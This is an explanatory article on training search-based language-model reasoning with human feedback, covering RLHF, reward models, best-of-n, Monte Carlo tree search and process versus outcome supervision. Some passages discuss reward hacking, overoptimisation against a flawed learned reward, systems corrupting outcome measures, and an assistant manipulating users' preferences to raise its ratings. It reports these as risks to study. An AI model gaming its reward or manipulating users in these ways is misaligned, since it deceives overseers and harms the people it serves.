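# Training search-based reasoning with human feedback, and the limits of human feedback as a training signal

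## How human feedback and search work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the system to score well on that second model. Search is a way of getting better results from a system during use. The system generates several candidate answers, steps or plans, and a score determines which to keep. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Search has a longer history in game-playing programs, and developers now also apply it to language models, often ones already trained with RLHF.

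RLHF permanently changes a model's parameters during training, while search leaves the parameters alone and changes only which output the user gets when the model is used. Both methods make high-scoring outputs more likely, so their results depend on how well the score measures quality. When the score comes from people, it is limited by their judgement.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns the system's behaviour into a number, and the system learns by trial and error to increase that number. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule, and a slightly wrong rule can produce strange behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards. Learning the reward function from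 people's judgements removes the need to write it by hand.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. The researchers wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to score, so the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to score the system's behaviour. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach behaviours like the backflip.

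Training a language model follows the same outline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it responds to instructions. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

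A comparison shows only which of two answers a rater liked better. To get from many comparisons to a score for each answer, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

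When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 0.5. The chance rises to 0.73 if the first scores one point higher, and to 0.88 if it scores two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and that number is the learned reward. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

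loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the order is reversed. In the second case, training pushes the two scores back towards the rater's ordering. Adding five points to every answer changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A reward of 2 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other rewards.

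The plain formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap in scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, whatever the gap. This correction accounts for slips of attention but not for mistakes that raters make consistently, which the reward model still learns.

### Training against the learned reward

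In the last stage, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is normally a single number for the whole answer, which may be several hundred words long.

The reward model learned from answers of the kind the starting policy writes, and its scores are less dependable for other kinds. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence: take the answers that the new policy writes, compute for each the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, and average. The result is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they part. The full objective is then to maximise

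average reward − β × KL divergence from the original policy

where β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

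Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by rearranging the formula, which gives each answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its optimal to its original probability, plus β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the optimum. The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy is the optimum.

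Real training runs only approach this solution, because computing power is limited and a neural network cannot set the probability of each answer separately. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Halving β squares that factor. An answer that had zero probability under the original policy stays at zero, whatever its reward.

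Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the separate reward model. Their method trains the policy directly on the raters' comparisons, and the ratio of new to original probabilities acts as an implicit reward. A separate reward model is still convenient for search, which needs a score to rank candidates.

### Searching over whole answers and over steps

The simplest search method is best-of-n. The policy generates n complete answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. According to Lambert, related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use more computing power on each query.

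*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer. Suppose all possible answers are ranked by reward, with no ties, and F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the given answer. The chance that all n draws score no higher is then Fⁿ, so the probability of returning that answer is Fⁿ minus the same quantity for the answer ranked just below it. The returned answer outscores a fresh draw from the original policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4. Best-of-n can also easily miss rare answers. If the policy writes a brilliant solution once in a thousand attempts, a hundred draws will contain one less than 10% of the time.

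Best-of-n finishes every draft, even those that go wrong early. Step-level beam search instead scores unfinished answers and drops the low-scoring ones. Suppose it keeps four partial answers at a time. The policy writes four possible next steps for each, making sixteen longer partial answers. A scoring model rates all sixteen, the program keeps the best four, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete. This focuses the search budget on promising partial answers, but the search can't return to one it dropped, even if that one would have led to the best answer.

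Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a neglected branch. It comes from computer Go, where it became a core part of the program AlphaGo. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the version for language models, which has no opponent to outplay. The prompt is the root of a tree, each node is a partial answer and each branch is one possible next step. The program repeats a cycle of four phases:

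1. Selection: starting from the root, it walks down the tree, choosing one branch at each node, until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
2. Expansion: the policy writes one or more possible next steps from there, and the program adds them to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the program estimates how good the new partial answer is.
4. Backup: it carries that estimate back up the path to the root, updating the average score and the number of visits at every node along the way.

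Selection has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the program has barely tried. A common rule, known as UCT, takes the branch with the highest value of

average score of the branch + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of those visits that went down the branch, and c sets how strongly the program favors less-visited branches. If a node has had ten visits, eight to a branch with an average score of 0.6 and two to a branch with an average of 0.5, then with c = 1 the totals are 1.14 and 1.57, so the program visits the second branch next. If two more visits to that branch score only 0.2 each, its average falls to 0.35 and its total to 1.14, against 1.16 for the first branch, and the program switches back. Versions for language models often weight the second term by the probability that the policy gives to each step, so that the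 search tries likely steps first.

Evaluation is the hard phase, because an unfinished answer has no reward yet. The program can have the policy finish the answer several times and average the rewards, but this is slow. It can instead use a value model, which predicts from the unfinished answer how well the finished one will score. Developers train a value model on the policy's completed answers, using their rewards as targets. Lambert distinguishes this from a process reward model, which scores whether individual steps are sound. The two can disagree, since a sound step may not help reach a good answer. A value model also goes out of date when the policy changes, because it was trained to predict how well the earlier policy's answers would score. If its targets came from a learned reward model, it learns to predict that model's scores, including their errors.

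### Searching inside a chain of thought

In all these methods, an ordinary program outside the model keeps the list of candidates, calls the scoring model and applies the rule. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 do something similar without such a program. Before they answer, they write a long chain of thought, in which they may try an approach, give it up and try another. For hard problems, it can run to thousands of words. Lambert reproduces the chain of thought R1 wrote before a short poem about a goldfish. It includes possible words for the bowl and the fish's movement, a possible theme and a rough number of stanzas.

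This difference affects what human feedback can influence. When an outside program runs the search, every candidate has an explicit score, and developers can replace the scoring model, cap the search budget or inspect the rejected branches. A chain of thought is a single sample from the policy, however many ideas it contains. No separate model ranks the alternatives in it, and the policy's parameters, set by training, determine when it drops an idea. For reasoning models, much of that training uses checkable rewards, which come from a test or an answer key rather than human judgment. Lambert reports that many developers remove the KL penalty in this kind of training so that the model can move further from its starting point.

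People's judgements can shape the search within a model's chain of thought through the rewards used in training, and people can read the chain of thought afterwards, but they cannot easily steer the search from branch to branch. A developer can combine this inner search with a search over whole answers by drawing n answers, each with its own long chain of thought, and returning the one with the highest score.

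### The same pull towards the reward

A small example shows how alike RLHF and best-of-n are. Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. It gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and the learned reward is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

The RLHF optimum at β = 1 is found by multiplying each probability by exp(reward), then dividing by the total. A stays at 0.6, B rises to 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, and C rises to 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Dividing by their sum, 2.154, gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With best-of-4, the user gets A only if all four draws are A, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ = 0.13. All four draws are A or B with a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the user gets B with probability 0.66 − 0.13 = 0.53 and C with the remaining 0.34.

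| | Reward | Original policy | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| KL divergence from the original | | 0 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Both methods lower the probability of A and more than triple that of C. Best-of-4 earns a higher average reward but moves further from the original distribution, so it scores slightly lower on RLHF's objective, reward minus KL divergence (0.69 against 0.77).

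The table doesn't show that best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, while RLHF also depends on their size. If the reward of C rose from 2 to 10, best-of-4 would return the same mixture as before, but the RLHF optimum would put more than 99.9% of its probability on C. A single answer with far too high a reward is therefore a greater danger to RLHF training than to best-of-n, at least if the training gets close to its optimum.

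The effects of the two methods also add up when developers use both with one reward model. If they draw four answers from the RLHF optimum instead of the original policy and return the best, C comes out 81% of the time, up from 10% before either method is applied. Developers can also train a model on the results of search. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n winners, which builds the result of the search into the model and avoids repeating the search for every user.

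Best-of-n has no β, but n alone limits how far it can drift from the original policy. Many papers gave the KL divergence as exactly log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound. It is exact in the idealised case where the policy never writes the same answer twice, so that only an answer's rank matters. In that case, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of possible answers that score below it. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning answers gives the formula. Repeated answers make the true divergence smaller. In the example, the bound for n = 4 is 0.64 and the actual figure is 0.52. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never passes log 2, about 0.69, however large n is.

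The bound on KL divergence grows slowly, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. A small divergence does not guarantee safety, because KL divergence measures how far the odds have shifted, and a small shift in the wrong direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs a case with one overrated answer and two altered policies. The policy that moves away from that answer has a KL divergence of 0.28, while the policy that moves towards it has a divergence of only 0.013.

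### True quality, raters' judgements and the learned reward

So far we have taken the rewards as given, without asking whether answer C deserved its 2. Three things are easy to confuse here. True quality is how well an answer does what the developers want, whether or not anyone can tell. A rater's judgement is what a particular person, with limited time and knowledge, thinks of the answer. The learned reward is the reward model's estimate of what raters would think.

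Suppose one of two summaries of a medical paper reads better but misstates a dose. The accurate summary has the higher true quality, but a rater who does not check the dose prefers the fluent one. The reward model then learns from thousands of such comparisons and may add errors of its own, for instance by treating length as a sign of quality where the raters would not have. More comparisons from the same raters can reduce the reward model's own errors, but they don't correct the preference for the summary with the wrong dose, because the raters would still miss the mistake.

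If the learned reward is too high by the same amount for every answer, RLHF and best-of-n behave just as they would without the error. Errors cause problems when they change how answers rank. Wahi gives an example with five possible answers, in which the rarest has a true quality of 0.10 but the highest learned reward, 1.00. Training and best-of-n both improve the results at first, then make them worse when pushed harder, a pattern known as overoptimisation. The true quality values in this example are invented. In practice, developers have to approximate true quality with independent tests or expert review, which have their own faults.

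### Where people can come in

Having people choose the best answer directly is too slow for a large search. Finding the best of 1,000 candidates by comparing them in pairs takes 999 comparisons. The contractors took four seconds to compare two-second clips. At that pace, choosing a single answer would take more than an hour, and text takes longer to read. Developers therefore mostly collect human judgements in advance and use them to train the scoring model, and they have to decide what raters should look at when making those judgements.

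Raters most often judge finished answers, which is called outcome feedback. They compare complete outputs, and the learned reward is then used to pick the winner of a best-of-n search or score the completed answers in a tree. Raters can instead mark each step of the reasoning, which is called step feedback, and a model trained on their marks can prune weak branches while the search is still running. When the system is going to act, for example by sending messages or changing files, a person can review the plan before the system carries it out. Direct judgement is practical here because only one plan needs approval, even though the search may have considered hundreds. Developers can also use tests, answer keys and proof checkers wherever those can settle the question, and have raters judge only the results that nothing else can check.

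## The case for scoring finished answers

Most readers can tell a clear summary from a muddled one, even if they could not have written the clear one themselves, and nobody has found a formula that can make this judgment. Supporters of outcome feedback therefore argue that people's preferences over finished answers should be the objective, and that the search should be free to find whatever answers satisfy those preferences. Raters then do not need to know how an answer was produced, and developers do not need to define a good intermediate step.

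When researchers first tried scoring finished answers from language models, the main alternative was imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce examples that people wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training raises the probability of the exact text in the example, so it doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. They add that it teaches the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) note in *WebGPT* that a model trained only on demonstrations is also unlikely to get far beyond the people who gave them. Comparisons avoid this limit, because a person can prefer an answer that is better than anything they would have written.

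An automatic metric is another possible objective. The usual one for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimize summaries for ROUGE and, separately, for a reward learned from comparisons. The summaries optimized for ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and raters liked them much less, even at their peak, than those optimized for the learned reward.

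### Selecting among finished answers

OpenAI's summarisation project collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, which took raters thousands of hours. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so people disagreed even on this fairly simple task. After reinforcement learning on the learned reward, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that raters preferred to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. With length held constant, the preference for the feedback-trained models fell by about five percentage points.

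The team also tried best-of-n as a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. They drew between 8 and 512 summaries from the imitation-trained model and returned the one the reward model scored highest. They then sent some of the selected summaries to raters and trained the next reward model on the raters' judgments. This is a useful precaution because it trains the reward model on the unusual answers that a search tends to pick.

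WebGPT was a harder test of the idea, because each finished answer came at the end of a long series of actions. Nakano and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model could send queries to a search engine, follow links, scroll and quote passages, for up to 100 actions, before it wrote an answer with references. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers. The reward model learned only from people's judgments of the answers and their references, so no one had to judge individual clicks.

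In the largest version, the model made 64 separate attempts at each question, and the reward model picked the winner. Raters preferred these answers to those of the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model reached only 58%, and adding it to best-of-n brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for this:

- A model cannot know in advance which websites will turn out to be useful. With 64 attempts it can visit many more of them, and the reward model scores the results with hindsight.
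- The reward model had trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. It also makes the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves a later search with less to choose from.

The experiments did not distinguish between these explanations. The first partly involves spending more computing power on each question. The researchers found that, for a fixed computing budget, some selection among attempts was worthwhile but a lot was not. They used 4 attempts with their smallest model and 16 with their middle one.

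Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The second figure is less informative because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort replies, and the two kinds of answer differ in style even without the references. The first figure supports the case for comparisons, since a perfect imitator of the demonstrators should score about 50%. However, an imitator might still score higher by making fewer careless mistakes than people do.

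### Scoring branches inside a tree

As a byproduct, RLHF can produce a model that helps drop unpromising drafts early, which best-of-n cannot do. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the eventual reward minus the penalty for drift. Most developers discarded the value model after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a combination they call PPO-MCTS.

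Each branch in their tree is a single token, meaning a word or part of a word. The policy proposes likely next tokens, the value model scores the resulting fragments, and after a fixed number of runs the program commits to the token with the most visits. It then searches again for the next token. At each node, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

This rule, known as PUCT, is a variant of UCT that also uses p, the probability that the policy gives the branch. Q is the branch's average score. As before, N counts visits to the node, n counts visits to the branch, and c sets the weight on exploration. An unvisited branch has no average yet, so Liu and colleagues start its Q at the value of its parent node.

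To see how the rule works on a small tree, suppose an answer can open with A or B, with policy probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Opening A leads to the finished answers A1 (probability 0.8) or A2 (0.2), and opening B leads to B1 (0.6) or B2 (0.4). The value model scores the prompt alone at 0.5, A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. The reward model would give 0.3 to A1, 0.7 to B1 and 0.9 to B2. In this example, c is 1, there is no drift penalty, and the initial scoring of the prompt counts as one visit to the root.

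| Run | PUCT total, A | PUCT total, B | Path taken | New score | Q of A afterwards | Q of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | A | 0.4 (value model) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.92 | B | 0.6 (value model) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.86 | A, then A1 | 0.3 (reward model) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.90 | B, then B1 | 0.7 (reward model) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.92 | B, then B2 | 0.9 (reward model) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
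| 6 | 0.87 | 0.98 | B, then B2 | 0.9 (reward model) | 0.30 | 0.83 |

In the first run, both openings start with a Q of 0.5, so the program tries A, which the policy prefers. A scores poorly, so the second run tries B. From the third run on, the program reaches finished answers, and their rewards replace the value model's estimate for the opening above them. In the fifth run, at the second level, B1 has a Q of 0.7 and a total of 0.7 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 1.12. B2 has no visits yet, so its Q is set to B's original 0.6, and its total is 0.6 + 0.4 × √2 = 1.17. The program therefore tries B2 and finds the best answer in the tree. After six runs, B has four visits and A has two, and B2 has more visits than B1, so the program chooses B and then B2. The policy alone would have written B2 only 12% of the time.

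### What the tree searches gained

In the same month, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried a similar search in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. They based their design on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. They trained a new value model instead of reusing one from PPO, by sampling 50 answers to each prompt from the policy and scoring them with a reward model. The table shows some of both teams' results. Higher numbers are better, except for toxicity.

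| Experiment | Where the reward came from | Without search | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, chatbot replies | Raters' comparisons | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Liu and colleagues, positive sentiment | A sentiment classifier | 52% | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues, toxicity | An automatic toxicity scorer | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Feng and colleagues, following instructions | A public reward model trained on preference data | 0.32 | 2.22 |
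| Feng and colleagues, school maths problems | Correct answers | 41% | 52% |

Only the chatbot and instruction experiments tested search on a reward learned from human preferences, and their gains look very different. Much of the difference probably comes from the models they started with. Liu and colleagues searched with a policy that had already been through RLHF, so the easiest improvements had already been made. Feng and colleagues searched with GPT-2, a small model that had not been through RLHF. When they trained that model with PPO instead, it reached 2.53 without search. Search therefore provided most of the gain that RLHF would have, without changing the model.

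The evidence from human raters is limited. In the chatbot experiment, raters preferred the replies found by search to the ordinary ones by five percentage points. The instruction experiment used no raters, and its scores show only that the search found answers the reward model rated highly.

On the instruction task, best-of-n did worse than tree search, reaching 1.52 with about three times as many calls to the model. On the maths problems, it did about as well as tree search once both generated a similar amount of text. In the sentiment experiment, the main comparison by Liu and colleagues understates best-of-n, at 51%, because it used the value model to choose the output. With the reward model choosing, best-of-n reached 72%, still well short of tree search's 87%. Ten times as much PPO training came close to tree search, at 86%, but the text was less fluent. The researchers roughly estimate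 that tree search with 20 runs per token makes generation about 40 times slower, before any savings from reusing parts of the tree.

These experiments used models far smaller than today's, and later work has not made it easier to tell how much the search itself contributes. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 300 recent reasoning papers and concluded that progress is often hard to compare across methods. A gain may come from the prompt, the design of the scoring model or a quirk of the benchmark rather than better reasoning.

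### A reward that steers and a reward that trains

In the methods described so far, the reward guides one search at a time and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model on what a search finds, as Meta did with Llama 2. In their 2025 survey of the field, Wei and colleagues make the difference between guiding a search and training the model their central distinction, and complain that much of the literature blurs it.

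The same reward model can steer a search or train the language model. When it steers a search, a mistake spoils the answer to one prompt, and developers can quickly swap in a better reward model. Mistakes in training also affect answers to other prompts, including those where nobody runs a search, and they last until someone retrains the language model. In return, training gives later users some of the benefit of search without a new search.

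One way to train on a search is to turn its branches into preference pairs. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) build a tree of reasoning steps for each problem. At each level, they compare the steps that follow the same partial answer and pair the one with the highest Q, as the preferred step, with the one with the lowest, as the rejected step. They then train the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The tree in the worked example would supply two pairs, B over A and B2 over B1.

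Because the two steps in a pair share everything that came before them, the comparison isolates the point where the paths part. Two whole answers may differ in dozens of ways, and a verdict between them does not show which difference mattered. The labels are uncertain, though, so Xie and colleagues soften them according to the visit counts. They assume that a label is wrong with probability

1 / (visits to preferred step / visits to rejected step + 1)

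With four visits to B and two to A, this gives 1/3. If B had 18 visits and A still had two, it would fall to 1/10.

The researchers alternate between searching with the current policy and training on the new pairs, and they prove that fresh pairs can matter. Suppose the pairs come from a fixed source that almost never produces a particular bad answer that the current policy often writes. The data will then rarely include a pair in which that answer loses. If the chance of drawing it is at most one in 1,000 and training runs for 50 rounds, there is at least a 90% chance that some policy could fit every pair perfectly and still write the bad answer as often as before. Sampling from the current policy removes the problem in this idealised setting, because answers the policy writes often also appear often in the pairs.

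Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.8% on school maths problems, from 28.9% to 34.7% on competition maths and from 60.6% to 76.4% on science questions. No raters took part, and the scores in the tree combined an answer key with the model's own estimate of whether each step was right. Xie and colleagues therefore show that branches can make good training pairs, but not that human preferences could supply the labels. If a developer replaced the answer key with a learned reward, the model would be trained on thousands of judgements about steps, all derived from raters' judgements of whole answers.

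### Imitating the search, then searching again

The other way to train on a search is to have the policy imitate what the search found, as AlphaZero did. Search improves on the policy's first guesses, and training teaches the policy to make those improved choices first, so the next search starts from better guesses. In the version for language models, the policy trains only on the good answers from the tree, while the value model trains on both good and bad ones.

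Feng and colleagues ran one round of this loop. On the instruction task, the policy's reward without search rose from 0.39 to 1.87. Imitating the better half of ten ordinary samples raised it only to 1.16, so the tree supplied better examples. Search with the updated policy and value model reached 2.67, up from 2.22 before the update and slightly above the 2.53 that PPO reached without search. The tree mattered less on school maths, where accuracy without search rose from 41.4% to 47.9%, compared with 47.5% after training on correct answers from ordinary sampling.

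A policy can also imitate the search itself, including its wrong turns. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) used Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They started with a small model trained on 500,000 written-out searches, in which a program tries an operation, fails and backs up. When the model's own attempt failed, they inserted a correct step and let the model continue from there. Three rounds of training on the successful traces, with their mistakes left in, improved accuracy by 13%, and reinforcement learning extended the gain to 20%. They again used correctness to select the traces, not human preferences. These traces resemble the search that reasoning models carry out in their chain of thought.

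Such loops carry an extra danger when the reward is learned from raters. As the previous section showed, RLHF and best-of-n add to each other's effects when they share a reward model. Each round of search and imitation adds to those effects again, whether or not the top-scoring answers were scored correctly.

### Scores for fragments that no rater saw

Tree search has a weakness that best-of-n avoids, because it prunes half-written answers and so needs scores for text that no rater judged. The raters compared finished answers, and the reward model in the summarisation project scored only entire summaries. The value model can score partial answers, but its scores are two steps removed from human judgement. It predicts how the reward model will score the finished answer the policy is likely to write, and the reward model predicts what raters would say.

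The usual defence of the value model is that it trains on unfinished text from the policy it will guide. The chatbot experiment gives this some support. When Liu and colleagues replaced the value model with the reward model in the tree search, the average reward was 1.700, below the 1.718 that the policy earned without search. With the value model, it was 1.753. The reward model did much better on fragments in the sentiment experiment, where it reached 81% against the value model's 87%. This is probably because a few words can show whether a text is cheerful, whereas the helpfulness of a reply depends heavily on parts not yet written.

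Even a purpose-built value model worked poorly when the program followed it one token at a time. For the chatbot, choosing each token by value alone from the policy's most likely suggestions cut the average reward to 0.89. In Feng and colleagues' instruction experiment, always taking the highest-value branch scored −1.30, compared with 0.32 for the policy without search. The value models helped only when the program looked several tokens ahead and averaged many scores.

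Averaging cannot correct the score of a branch that the search stops visiting. In the worked example, suppose the value model had scored opening B at 0.1 instead of 0.6. The program would have visited B once, used the other five runs on A, and never reached the answer worth 0.9. With more runs, it would eventually return to B, but a real tree has far more than two branches at each node.

Even a perfectly accurate value model could mislead the search, because it predicts the average outcome and the search is meant to find the best one. Suppose one opening leads to a poor answer scoring 0.2 nine times in ten and an excellent answer scoring 1.0 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.28. The value model would rate it below an opening that always leads to a mediocre answer scoring 0.5, although a thorough search would find a better answer from the first. The search also tends to reach text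 that the policy would seldom write, and the value model has had little training on such text. In their chatbot experiment, Liu and colleagues could not apply the drift penalty inside the tree because of how PPO had rescaled the rewards, and they warn that leaving it out increases the risk of reward hacking.

Developers can check a fragment's score by having the policy finish it many times and averaging the rewards, but this only tests the value model against the reward model. To test it against human judgment, raters would have to compare many finished answers for each fragment. They could instead judge the steps directly, which would give the search human labels for unfinished work but take far more of the raters' time.

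## The case for judging each reasoning step

A correct answer can come from bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a language model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Feedback on the result alone would reward the nonsensical working along with the correct answer.

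Supporters of step feedback want people to judge each step of the reasoning. A search can then use a process reward model trained on those judgments to drop a branch at its first bad step.

### The argument for supervising process

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought, makes the general case for judging each reasoning step. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds. Developers would break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, and people would demonstrate or judge each piece. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements help, a system could search for studies, check each one's design and participants, discard the weak ones and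 combine the rest.

Ought gives two reasons for judging each reasoning step. The first is that some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce results too late to train on. Training on outcomes therefore improves AI fastest at tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos. The second is that systems can game outcome measures. If corrupting the measurement is easier than doing the job well, a capable enough system will eventually corrupt it.

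Uesato and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction could raise its score by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters instead judge each action on its merits, a later change in the users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence people, but training would no longer give it an incentive to do so.

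A drawback of judging each step is that the rater has to understand it. A developer can optimise a chip layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Raters also see only the steps the model writes, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer, as Uesato and colleagues point out.

Ought concedes that training a whole system on one overall measure almost always improves that measure, and that this approach has won in computer vision and language processing. It places WebGPT between this approach and judging each step, because WebGPT works in recognisable stages but was trained on ratings of its final answers.

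### Right answers and right reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison on a language task, using school maths problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among right answers, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. To label the steps, annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, if any, in the model's solution. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. After cleaning the data, the researchers had labels for 1,560 solutions.

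In each row below, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The program then chose among them by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

| How the policy was trained | How the program chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
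| On final answers only | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on full solutions and needed far less human input, but it produced worse reasoning. The two kinds of reward model barely differed. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough. The 3.5% in the last row becomes 0.5% if both raters must find a mistake, and 6.5% if only one must.

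The reward model trained on outcomes had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their ratings.

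### 800,000 labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style maths problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable and moved towards a solution, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution.

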